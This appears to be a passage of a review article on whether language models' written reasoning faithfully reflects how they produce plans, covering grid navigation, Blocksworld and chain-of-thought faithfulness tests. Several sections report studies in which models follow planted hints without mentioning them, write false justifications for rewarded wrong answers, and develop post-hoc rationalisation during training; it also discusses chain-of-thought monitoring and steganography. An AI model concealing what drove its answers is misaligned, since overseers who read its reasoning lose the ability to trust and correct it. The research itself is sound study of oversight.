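# Do language models' written rationales match the plans they produce?

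## Plans, written reasoning and the meaning of faithfulness

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a planning task, such as finding a route around obstacles, putting blocks in order or choosing a path for a car, it can reply with the plan alone or write out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually reads as an account of how the model reached the plan, but it may not be one. Researchers have found that models sometimes produce correct plans after reasoning full of errors, and sometimes give the same answer even when someone alters the reasoning before it.

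Whether written reasoning is faithful matters in practice because developers now read it to supervise their systems. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe this monitoring as one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI, but also as under threat.

### Planning problems and the programs that check them

A planning problem consists of states, actions, a start and a goal. A state is one way the world can be, for instance a robot's position on a map. An action turns one state into another, and the rules allow it only in certain states. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the start to the goal. It is valid if the rules allow every action and the last one reaches the goal.

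Here s₀ is the start state, G is the set of goal states, and T(s, a) is the state that action a produces from state s. A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ produces the states sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan is valid if the rules allow each aᵢ in state sᵢ₋₁ and sₙ belongs to G.

In a simple example, a robot stands at the bottom left of a grid three cells wide and two cells high. The goal is at the bottom right, and a wall fills the cell between them. The robot can move one cell up, down, left or right. "Up, right, right, down" is a valid plan, but "right, right" fails at its first action because the wall blocks the robot.

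A short program can check whether a plan works. It tracks the robot's cell, applies the actions in turn, stops at any forbidden move and compares the last cell with the goal. It doesn't need a reference answer, so it accepts any valid route. Most other uses of language models, such as giving legal advice, can't be checked this conclusively by a program.

Sometimes a program can check the reasoning as well. If the model writes its reasoning as a log of search steps, each line gives a cell, the length of the path to it and the cell to try next, and the program can check whether each line follows from the map and the earlier lines. Reasoning in ordinary language is harder to check, so experimenters rely on human readers or a second language model to judge it.

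### How a model writes before it answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token the model computes a probability for every candidate from all the text so far. The software picks one candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *CausalFlip* (2026) gives the usual notation: for a question x, the output z splits into reasoning s and an answer y, and the probability of the whole output is a product over its tokens,

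P(z | x) = ∏ₜ P(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

When the model generates the first token of the answer, its input includes both the question and the reasoning. The formula does not determine how much each contributes to that token.

A model's chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps it writes before its answer. "Reasoning trace" is the wider term for all the text before the answer, whether in ordinary language or as a log of search steps. The rationale is the part of a trace that states why the plan is right. Writing such text might help the model because a forward pass, the computation behind a single token, has a fixed depth, and every later pass can use the results already written.

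A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Often this is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. On the small grid, "up, right, right, down" would earn the same outcome reward whether it followed a careful survey of the cells or a false claim about where the wall stands. Rewarding only the answer may do no harm on familiar problems. It could matter more on out-of-distribution problems, which differ in kind or size from those in training or in the prompt, because a habit that worked by luck is less sure to carry over to them than a sound procedure.

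### Four properties that need separate names

People often say that a model "reasoned correctly" and leave open which of several things they mean.

| Property | When it holds | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | The rules allow every action and the plan reaches the goal | Run a checker on the plan |
| Valid trace | Every step in the trace is correct for the problem at hand | Check the steps one by one |
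| Useful reasoning | Its presence makes the answers better, whatever it says | Compare answers with and without it |
| Faithful reasoning | It reports the process that in fact produced the answer | No direct check; infer it from experiments |

A valid trace can be unfaithful. Suppose the prompt for the small grid contains a stray note with the route "up, right, right, down", and this note determines the model's answer. In its trace, the model writes that the cell above the start is free, the top row is clear and the goal is below the right end of that row. Every step is correct, but the trace omits the note that the route came from.

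An invalid trace can be useful. Suppose the same model, when it has to answer at once, replies "right, right", which sends the robot into the wall. When it can reason first, it writes that the grid has three rows and that the wall blocks the lowest, so the robot should leave that row, cross and come back down. The grid has only two rows, so the trace contains a false step, but the plan that follows is correct. If this happens across many grids, the reasoning is useful.

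*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scores an answer as more unfaithful the more it depends on reasoning steps whose meaning does not support it. Across datasets and models, this unfaithfulness score had no consistent link with whether the answer was right, but it rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

Faithfulness depends on what caused the plan, so agreement between the rationale and the plan cannot establish it. Researchers on driving models have formalised this agreement as consistency conditions, but a rationale may match a plan perfectly through post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model writes the rationale to fit an answer it reached by other means.

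### Two routes from question to answer

The question can shape a model's written reasoning, which then shapes its answer. The model can also compute the answer internally from the question, without the written reasoning affecting it. Both processes can contribute to the same answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, diagrammed the possible causal links between instruction, reasoning and answer, and tested which diagram fitted a given model on a given task. When adding long numbers, GPT-3.5 scored 78.2% with its own written steps. It scored 76.8% when given perfect steps instead and 76.4% when given steps with randomly changed digits, and neither change was significant. When the researchers kept the steps fixed but added a sentence to the instruction suggesting a wrong sum, accuracy fell to 22.8%. The model's answers on this task evidently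 depended on the instruction and hardly at all on the steps.

The same model showed the opposite pattern on grade-school word problems. Changing digits in the steps cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the wrong suggestion had no effect. The balance between the routes therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a finding about arithmetic may not hold for mazes.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) quantifies the two routes. The direct effect is the change in the answer when an experimenter alters the question but keeps the reasoning fixed. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the experimenter keeps the question but substitutes the reasoning that the altered question would have produced. On a grid, one would measure the direct effect by moving the wall and keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect by leaving the wall in place and substituting the trace for the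 moved wall.

Models have become much better at solving planning puzzles without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 post, reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to give its answer as the first token. It got 70% right on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs, compared with 37% for the earlier GPT-5.5. On chess puzzles, Astra got 78% and GPT-5.5 got 34%. Sudoku remained hard for Astra, at 31%. The tasks required a one-token answer rather than a written plan, so the scores measure how much a model can look ahead before it writes any text. They show that a correct answer to a planning puzzle is weak evidence that the model reached it through the reasoning written beside it.

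Davies and Bearman describe two further ways that a trace can be unfaithful, even when the model depends on it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words do not reflect that computation. Or the words may carry information in a code that a reader cannot detect, which is called steganography.

### Tests that change the reasoning

The standard experiments are interventions, which change the reasoning trace to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four of them. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they collected 100 reasoning samples, which averaged four sentences.

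The experimenters cut the reasoning short by keeping only its first few sentences, or none, and asking for the answer immediately. If that answer matches the one given after the full reasoning, it suggests that the model had decided before writing the remaining sentences. They also had another model rewrite one sentence with an error, then let the original model continue from there. In one example, the model calculated 24% of 30% and got the right answer, 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, it got 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, so the altered text had clearly changed its answer.

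For both tests, the group plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of zero means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
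| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71%, 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on ARC Easy. The LogiQA results show that a model's answers can depend on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Answers on LogiQA depended on the reasoning more than those on any other task except AQuA, yet the reasoning raised accuracy by about one point.

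The effect of reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. In sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models and easier sums both made the answer more likely to be the same with and without reasoning, since a model that can already do the task depends less on written reasoning.

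To test whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information, the researchers had a model that had not seen the question reword the opening. The original model then continued from the new wording. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably carried none. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra computation alone would help. It did not, and accuracy dropped slightly on two tasks.

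That last result is now out of date. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. With this filler, the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72% on questions that combine one remembered fact with an addition, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The team could also read intermediate values from the model's internal activity at the filler positions. When they transplanted that activity from one problem into another, the answer often changed, and sometimes became the other problem's answer. Filler can therefore be useful even though it contains no reasoning steps that could be valid.

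In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three tasks. Filler improved results by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one set-up, filler still helped when the filler positions had no access to the question, so some of the benefit must come from something other than hidden work on the problem.

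In all these tests, researchers had no independent view of the model's real process to compare with the text, a limit that Lanham and colleagues acknowledged. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into its text, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake further on. Researchers still disagree about how much they can infer from unfaithful text about the process behind an answer. The tests also mostly evaluate whole responses. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that they seldom show what a single step contributes, and cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

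### Tests that plant a hint

Another approach leaves the reasoning alone and adds a known influence on the answer to the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using the hard reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They built a bias into the prompt's worked examples, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues noted that these settings were adversarial by design. The results show that unfaithful reasoning occurs, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

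Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the same kind of test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and false metadata containing an answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

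The researchers then trained Claude with outcome rewards on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that relying more on its written reasoning would make that reasoning more faithful. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic cautioned that the quizzes were contrived and perhaps too easy to require written reasoning.

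Later measurements vary so widely that no single percentage deserves much trust. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure, and Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. Changing the judge raised the average rate from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same responses.

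In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested an argument that bears more closely on planning. Scott Emmons and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that a model can hide its use of a hint only if the hint is easy to use, because work that takes more computation than one forward pass allows has to appear in the text. Dhoot's team added hints pointing to wrong answers to graduate-level science questions that each model could normally answer. The simple hint gave the wrong option in a metadata tag. The complex hint required a calculation to find it, such as (X + D) mod 4 with letters numbered from A = 0, which gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or option C.

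All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often without mentioning them. The rate at which models followed hints without mentioning them exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points in the most transparent models and by 38 in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this excess was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them in its reasoning. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that failed to decode a hint from one that decoded it and kept its own answer.

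Which tasks are hard enough to require written work depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed it to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 needed hardly any. The Tower of London scores suggest that the need for written work is also shrinking for long plans.

Dhoot and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After training on sample answers, its reasoning often derived the right option, noted the conflict with the hint, and then openly switched to the hinted option. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, the model followed hints in 15% of cases, down from 19%. When it did follow one, its reasoning was more likely to argue towards the hinted option and present it as the model's own conclusion. Concealment in these cases rose from 43% to 57%. This is post-hoc rationalisation emerging during training,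 though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

Hint tests are suited to finding rationalisation, but they can miss a reasoning trace that works as scaffolding or contains a code. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend a suite of tests that also includes paraphrasing the reasoning and changing it directly. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which covers the period up to mid-October 2026, found that none of them publishes results from a full suite.

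## Finding a route around obstacles on a grid

Grid navigation is a convenient test of written reasoning because a few sentences can describe the whole problem and a short program can check any route. *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Path Planning from Natural Language (PPNL). Its basic problems use six-by-six grids with one to five randomly placed obstacles. The prompt lists the obstacles, the start and the goal in English, and the model replies with a series of moves up, down, left or right. A program then checks whether the route is valid and compares it with a shortest route found by A*, a standard search algorithm.

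### Four ways of prompting GPT-4

Every prompt gave GPT-4 some solved examples. The plainest prompt paired each problem with its correct moves. The position-tracking prompt also had GPT-4 write down its position after each move. In the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 stated the direction of the goal and of the obstacles before it chose how to start. The last prompt used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading feedback.

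| Prompt | Success | Success with 4 or 5 obstacles | Routes with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only (best of three versions) | 54.2% | 47.1% | 66.2% |
| Position tracking | 75.7% | 67.0% | 75.7% |
| Chain of thought | 78.7% | 71.0% | 80.8% |
| ReAct, with warnings and up to three tries | 96.1% | 94.3% | 100% |

Writing down positions clearly helped GPT-4. With examples only, about 12 routes in 100 were legal but ended somewhere other than the goal. With position tracking, this never happened, and every failed route ran into an obstacle.

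Chain of thought scored three points higher than position tracking, but that gap may be due to chance. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so the researchers tested it on only 336 of these problems, and each score has a margin of error of more than four points either way.

The ReAct score is much higher, but ReAct combined reasoning with two other kinds of help, feedback and chances to revise. The software told GPT-4 its current location and warned it when it was one step away from an obstacle. GPT-4 could then revise its plan up to three times. The warnings largely explain why it made no illegal moves. None of the four prompts offered warnings without reasoning, or extra tries without warnings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Extra tries alone could raise the score a lot. Three independent attempts with a 78.7% chance each would include at least one success 99% of the time, although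 real attempts are less independent because GPT-4 is more likely to fail on a grid it has already failed on. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 with ReAct planned only a few steps ahead and had to adjust often.

### A small model that wrote no reasoning

The same researchers trained T5-base, a much smaller language model, on about 16,000 solved problems. It wrote only moves, and on new grids like those in its training examples it succeeded 97.9% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4 with chain of thought. On grids with 6 to 11 obstacles, more than either model had seen in its examples, T5-base succeeded 85.7% of the time, while GPT-4 with chain of thought fell to 54.4%.

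On seven-by-seven grids the order reversed, with T5-base dropping to 54.8% and GPT-4 with chain of thought reaching 83.6%. Many of T5-base's routes stopped short of the goal, on average by about a move and a half, but 88.2% were legal, so most of its failures were not collisions. T5-base had learned to avoid obstacles without writing about them, but its ability to reach the goal seems to have depended on the size of its training grids.

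Many problems have several equally short routes. T5-base gave the same route as A* 97.0% of the time, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4 with chain of thought. T5-base had evidently learned to imitate the A* program that produced its training data, including how it breaks ties.

### Routes that succeed by luck

A valid route need not come from a model that knows where the obstacles are. Take a grid of four by four cells, numbered from 0 to 3 in each direction, with the start at the bottom left, (0,0), and the goal at the top right, (3,3). A shortest route has three moves right and three moves up, in any order, which gives C(6,3) = 20 routes. The number that pass through a cell (x, y) is the number of ways to reach it times the number of ways to go on from it:

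C(x + y, x) × C(6 − x − y, 3 − x).

The number of shortest routes through cell (1,1) is 2 × 6 = 12. If an obstacle stands there, a planner that ignores it and picks one of the 20 shortest routes at random still succeeds 8 times in 20. Only 1 × 1 = 1 route passes through the corner cell (0,3), so with an obstacle there the same planner succeeds 19 times in 20. Averaged over all 14 possible positions for a single obstacle, its success rate is 64%.

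With the obstacle now at (1,1), a model might write: "The obstacle is at (2,1). I will go up the left side to the top row and then across to the goal, which keeps me clear of it." It might then answer "up, up, up, right, right, right". The route is valid, but the rationale puts the obstacle in the wrong cell.

At least three processes could have produced that answer. The model may have chosen a familiar route along the edge and written the reason afterwards. It may have computed the obstacle's true position internally but misstated it in the text. Or it may have followed its false rationale and still avoided the real obstacle. Of the 20 shortest routes, 11 avoid (2,1), and 5 of those also avoid (1,1), so a planner that followed the rationale and picked among those 11 at random would succeed 5 times in 11. One correct answer isn't enough to distinguish these processes, but many answers can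 help. A model that ignores obstacles should do far worse with one at (1,1) than with one at (0,3), while a model that avoids them should do about equally well on both.

The same kind of count gives a rough baseline for PPNL. If the start and goal are d moves apart, a direct route passes through d − 1 cells between them. On a six-by-six grid, 34 cells remain for k obstacles, so the probability that none of them blocks the route is C(35 − d, k) / C(34, k). The second column below averages this probability over random starts, goals and obstacle counts, so it is calculated from the benchmark's design rather than measured.

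| Grid | Ignoring all obstacles (estimate) | GPT-4, chain of thought | T5-base, moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, 1–5 obstacles | 74% | 76.3% | 96.9% |
| 6 by 6, 1–5 obstacles | 74–77% | 78.7% | 97.9% |
| 7 by 7, 1–5 obstacles | 79% | 83.6% | 54.8% |
| 6 by 6, 6–11 obstacles | 48% | 54.4% | 85.7% |

GPT-4 with chain of thought scored only a few points above a planner that heads straight for the goal and ignores the obstacles. With position tracking, GPT-4's score was even closer to this baseline. With four or five obstacles, the planner's estimated score is 67%, and GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

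On the six-by-six grids with one to five obstacles, whenever GPT-4 succeeded without feedback, its route was as short as possible, although nobody had asked for the shortest one. This also suggests that GPT-4 was going straight for the goal, which leads either to a shortest route or to a collision. If it had been noticing obstacles and steering around them, it would sometimes have taken a longer route than necessary and still arrived.

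These results don't prove that GPT-4 ignored the obstacles, since it may have avoided some and made other mistakes that left the total similar. The researchers show one grid where the position-tracking prompt led into an obstacle and chain of thought produced a valid route. But the scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 used what it wrote about obstacles. Goals that the obstacles cut off would make a better test, because GPT-4 couldn't reach them by luck. Its test sample included only two such goals, and it recognised neither as unreachable.

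The PPNL team (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2024) observed in *Look Further Ahead* that on small grids with scattered obstacles, models can often "serendipitously find a path" through the open space without any reliable way of avoiding obstacles. They therefore built 25 by 25 grids with large blocks or maze walls, and routes of up to 100 moves. GPT-4's success fell as the routes grew longer, and fell fastest in zig-zag mazes, which need many turns. The team left out chain of thought because they judged it costly and inaccurate over long routes. The harder grids removed most of the luck, but the results can't show whether written reasoning would have made up for its loss.

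Some later models also failed on mazes where a guess was very unlikely to succeed. *GraphWalk* (2026) tested seven OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, on ten-by-ten mazes in which half the cells were walls and the route took at least 15 steps. With the whole maze in the prompt, the models failed to find valid routes. If each cell has an even chance of being a wall, a 15-step route guessed without seeing the maze would avoid every wall about once in 16,000 tries.

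### Grading the reasons as well as the routes

A route checker would pass the answer that misplaced the obstacle at (1,1), so someone has to grade the rationale to catch the error. Five of PPNL's six metrics assess only the route, and the other assesses whether the model recognises unreachable goals. In *GridRoute*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared several prompts on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and sorted the failures into five types, such as diagonal moves and paths through obstacles, but they did not score the reasons given for routes that worked. They also found that more reasoning in the prompt did not always help. Chain of thought produced the fewest errors overall, but when they combined instructions for a search algorithm with solved examples, adding worked reasoning to the examples lowered the share of valid routes.

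Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, made the reasoning easier to inspect by having a model draw the state of the grid in text characters as it reasons, so that each drawing can guide the next step. They found that this method, Visualization-of-Thought, significantly improved performance on navigation and on fitting tiles into a grid. GPT-4 with these drawings outperformed models that could take images as input. Wu and colleagues analyzed the reasoning traces as well as the final answers.

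Drawn grids suit this purpose because each one is specific enough for a program to check. If the model draws itself in the second row after a move that leads to the third, the program can detect the mistake. A correct series of drawings would be a valid trace, though it still might not be what determined the route. Who draws the grid also matters. In *Look Further Ahead*, GPT-4 did poorly when the researchers supplied the map as a grid of digits, and often produced what looked like random moves. It did better when short Python code described the obstacles.

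Later work replaced the text characters with pictures. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) describes a model that generates images between its reasoning steps. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) goes further towards grading the process by judging the whole sequence of frames in which an image or video generator draws its path through a maze, not just the last frame. These frames can show a path crossing a wall, but they don't state the reasons for the path, so they can't reveal a false belief about why it is safe.

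For rationales in ordinary language, the nearest thing to a large-scale check on grids is a count of words in the responses of newer models. (Small transformers trained on maze search logs are a separate case, since a program can check their traces line by line.)

### What newer models write about obstacles

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested seven models on text grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells. The prompt gives the coordinates of every object, and the model must write the full series of turns and steps that brings it to a red ball. It may reason in writing first.

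On the smallest grids, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 99.6% of the time, more often than luck can explain. These grids have 36 usable cells inside the outer walls and contain four to seven obstacles. By the calculation used for PPNL, a route that ignored randomly placed obstacles would be clear about 61% of the time.

Yet only 41% of Opus's responses on these grids contained the word "check" or "block", which the researchers used as a rough sign that a response tested its route against the objects. This measure would miss a response that simply called the way clear. Many of the grids are also easy, since a direct or nearly direct route solves 79% of them. Even so, if Opus had ignored the objects in the other 59% of its responses, many of those routes should have failed, and almost none did. Opus must often have taken the objects into account without writing that it did so.

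On the largest grids, with 120 to 180 objects, every Opus response contained such words, and success fell to 60.8%. In the text of these responses, Opus works out how far away the ball is and proposes an L-shaped route. It then checks whether any listed object lies on that route. If one does, it shifts the route by a row or a column and checks again, and it takes the first route that appears clear. In one successful response, it found a ball in the column it had planned to follow and switched to a column three cells over.

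The problems Opus solves offer a partial test of whether it really plans this way, and so of whether its rationales are faithful. An L-shaped route is about as short as possible, so a model that relies on such routes should produce plans that are either nearly optimal or invalid, and it should fail where only a long detour works. Opus's results fit both predictions. Its successful plans stayed close to the reference length at every grid size, even as its success rate dropped. It solved 99% of problems that needed at most three actions beyond an unobstructed route, but only 5% of those that needed 17 or more. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model whose responses show almost no working, solved 29% of that last group.

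This is better evidence than agreement between one rationale and one plan, because the described procedure predicts which problems the model will fail. It is still limited, because Malek and colleagues based their account on one response that they read in full, and used a model to help check it against others. Problems with long detours also have long solutions, and success falls as solutions get longer, so length could explain the failures even if the model doesn't follow the described procedure.

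More checking did not mean better plans. On the largest grids, Opus's failed responses mentioned "block" 7.9 times on average, compared with 2.5 in successful ones. One failed response rejected a row, tried its neighbours, came back to the first row and then committed to a route it had only partly examined. Malek and colleagues think the models fail because they keep no record of the routes they have ruled out. If so, supplying such a record should help, while asking for more careful checks should not, but Malek and colleagues have not tested this.

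In their results, counting the best of three attempts, without any warnings, raised Opus's overall success from 77.2% to 85.9% and Kimi K2.5's from 74.9% to 95.0%. Repeated tries may well account for much of GPT-4's gain with ReAct.

The models were much better at following a given route than at finding one. For sequences of 26 actions or more, Opus correctly predicted the final position and direction 77% of the time. When the shortest known plan had more than 30 actions, it found a valid plan 22% of the time. The two tests used different grids, so the comparison is approximate, but a gap this large suggests that the main difficulty is finding the route.

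### Longer reasoning in mazes and path tracing

Malek and colleagues left each model's reasoning setting at its default, so longer reasoning might extend these limits. Two studies that tested this with pictures instead of text had mixed results.

In *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes both images and text, to solve mazes shown as pictures. Each version first learned from 8,000 examples in one style of reasoning. One style described the moves in words. Another gave coordinates, along with wrong turns and corrections. A third drew the path on the image step by step. The shortest gave only the route. The researchers then trained the versions on more mazes with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the routes.

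All the styles eventually reached 100% on the training mazes. Drawing on the image took about half as many training steps as describing the moves in words, but it did not raise the final accuracy. The route-only version learned faster still. It also did best on mazes larger than any in its training, both on seven-by-seven mazes after training on six-by-six ones and on ten-by-ten mazes after training on sizes up to nine-by-nine.

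So long reasoning was not necessary for this task, though the model may have worked out part of the route as it wrote. A route is a list of cells, and each cell the model writes becomes input for choosing the next, so the plan can serve partly as a reasoning trace. Leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee good results on larger grids, as T5-base showed. Du and colleagues used images, a bigger model and reinforcement learning, any of which could explain the difference. The long traces came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result may not hold for reasoning that a model develops through its own training.

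Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, studied the simpler skill of following a line. They showed models a spiral with eight coloured dots on it and asked for the order of the dots from start to end. Packing the turns of the spiral more tightly made the task much harder for the models, but not for people, who stayed near 99%. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on the loosest spirals and 20.3% on the tightest.

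Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points. Most of the other models gained little, although all of them wrote more as the spirals grew tighter. GPT-5.4's reasoning grew from about 500 tokens to more than 3,400.

The models' written reasoning also changed. On loose spirals, GPT-5.4 listed the dots in order along the line. On tight ones, it divided the spiral into rings and tried to work out how they joined. Kimi K3 estimated the centre of the spiral and sorted the dots by their distance from it, which may differ from their order along the line. Hong and colleagues treat such traces from closed models as evidence of behaviour, not as direct evidence of the models' internal mechanism.

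The researchers also asked each model to describe a general method for tracing the line. The models gave essentially the method a person would, which is to begin at the start and follow the visible line to the end, but they couldn't carry it out reliably. Adding those instructions to the prompt barely improved accuracy, and on tight spirals the reasoning still drifted towards reconstructing the shape.

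## Stacking blocks with a procedure shown in the prompt

Written instructions for tracing a line barely helped the models that Hong and colleagues tested. But tracing a line in a picture depends on vision as well as method, so instructions may help more with problems that can be solved just by following them. Blocksworld, a standard test problem in AI planning, is one of these, because one short procedure solves every instance.

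A Blocksworld problem has labelled blocks on a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can only take a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Suppose B sits on A, C stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with B at the bottom, A in the middle and C on top. This plan is valid:

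1. Unstack B from A.
2. Put down B.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

The hand has to move B first because A isn't clear. The general procedure is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

In table-to-stack problems, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the planner only has to stack them. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, and the goal fixes their order. A planner that stacked ten blocks in a random order would be right about once in 3.6 million tries, so luck matters much less here than on small grids.

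### Prompts from the general to the narrow

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked whether language models can learn a procedure for stacking blocks from worked examples in the prompt. They wrote several prompts, some showing reasoning that applied to more kinds of problem than others.

The most general prompt only added "let's think step by step". A second, the progression proof, could be used for any planning problem. It gave the state before and after each action and explained why the rules allowed that action. A third demonstrated the general Blocksworld procedure of taking towers apart and then rebuilding them. The narrow stacking prompt covered only the building stage, with example stacks two and three blocks high. For comparison, the team gave the models solved examples that contained plans but no reasoning.

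They tested the prompts on 261 table-to-stack problems with towers of 3 to 20 blocks, and a standard program checked the plans.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Varied examples, plans only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld procedure | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
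| Stacking examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking procedure | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

GPT-4 scored only 8.8% when the prompt included stacking examples without the demonstrated reasoning, and adding the reasoning raised the score by another 50 points. In the response printed in the paper, GPT-4 names each action in its reasoning and then copies the actions into the final plan, so the plan very probably depended on the written reasoning. However, the team scored only the plans, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct plans came with faulty reasoning.

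In Stechly and colleagues' results, the general procedure gave GPT-4 about 86% of the gain from the stacking procedure, and GPT-4-Turbo about 84%. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general procedure than with the narrow one, by a margin too large to be due to chance. These results don't support their conclusion that "only the most specific and least applicable prompt" came close to the gain from the stacking procedure.

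A better explanation is that the two successful prompts included instructions for choosing the next action. The progression proof shows why an action is allowed, but many allowed actions make no progress toward the goal. The general procedure contains almost the same building instructions as the narrow one, so on a table-to-stack problem the model only had to recognize that there were no towers to take apart.

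A second test, in which the team tried each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for, gives the claim more support. The team reports that worked reasoning made a meaningful difference only for the narrowest kinds of problem. But the wider ranges also contain harder problems, with towers to dismantle, so this test can't separate the effect of the prompt's generality from the effect of the task's difficulty.

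### Taller towers

Accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew, whichever prompt was used. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns in the examples, since a model that had learned the procedure should be able to apply it to towers of any height.

The overall scores suggest a less severe failure. If the 261 problems were spread roughly evenly over the heights, only about 6% of them had three blocks, and GPT-4's 59.3% score must include successes on many towers taller than any in its examples.

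Occasional errors could also produce a steep decline. A model that follows the procedure but gets each placement wrong 5% of the time would complete 90% of three-block towers (0.95²) but only 38% of twenty-block towers (0.95¹⁹). Its average over heights from 3 to 20 would be 60%, very close to GPT-4's score.

One test suggests that GPT-4-Turbo did not follow the procedure reliably. The team sampled five answers to each problem and kept the most common plan, a method that usually helps on multiple-choice questions. For most problems, the five plans were all different, and the model's score with the stacking prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%. A table-to-stack problem has only one shortest plan, which is the one the procedure gives, so when all five plans differed, at least four departed from it.

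### Long sums and wrong examples

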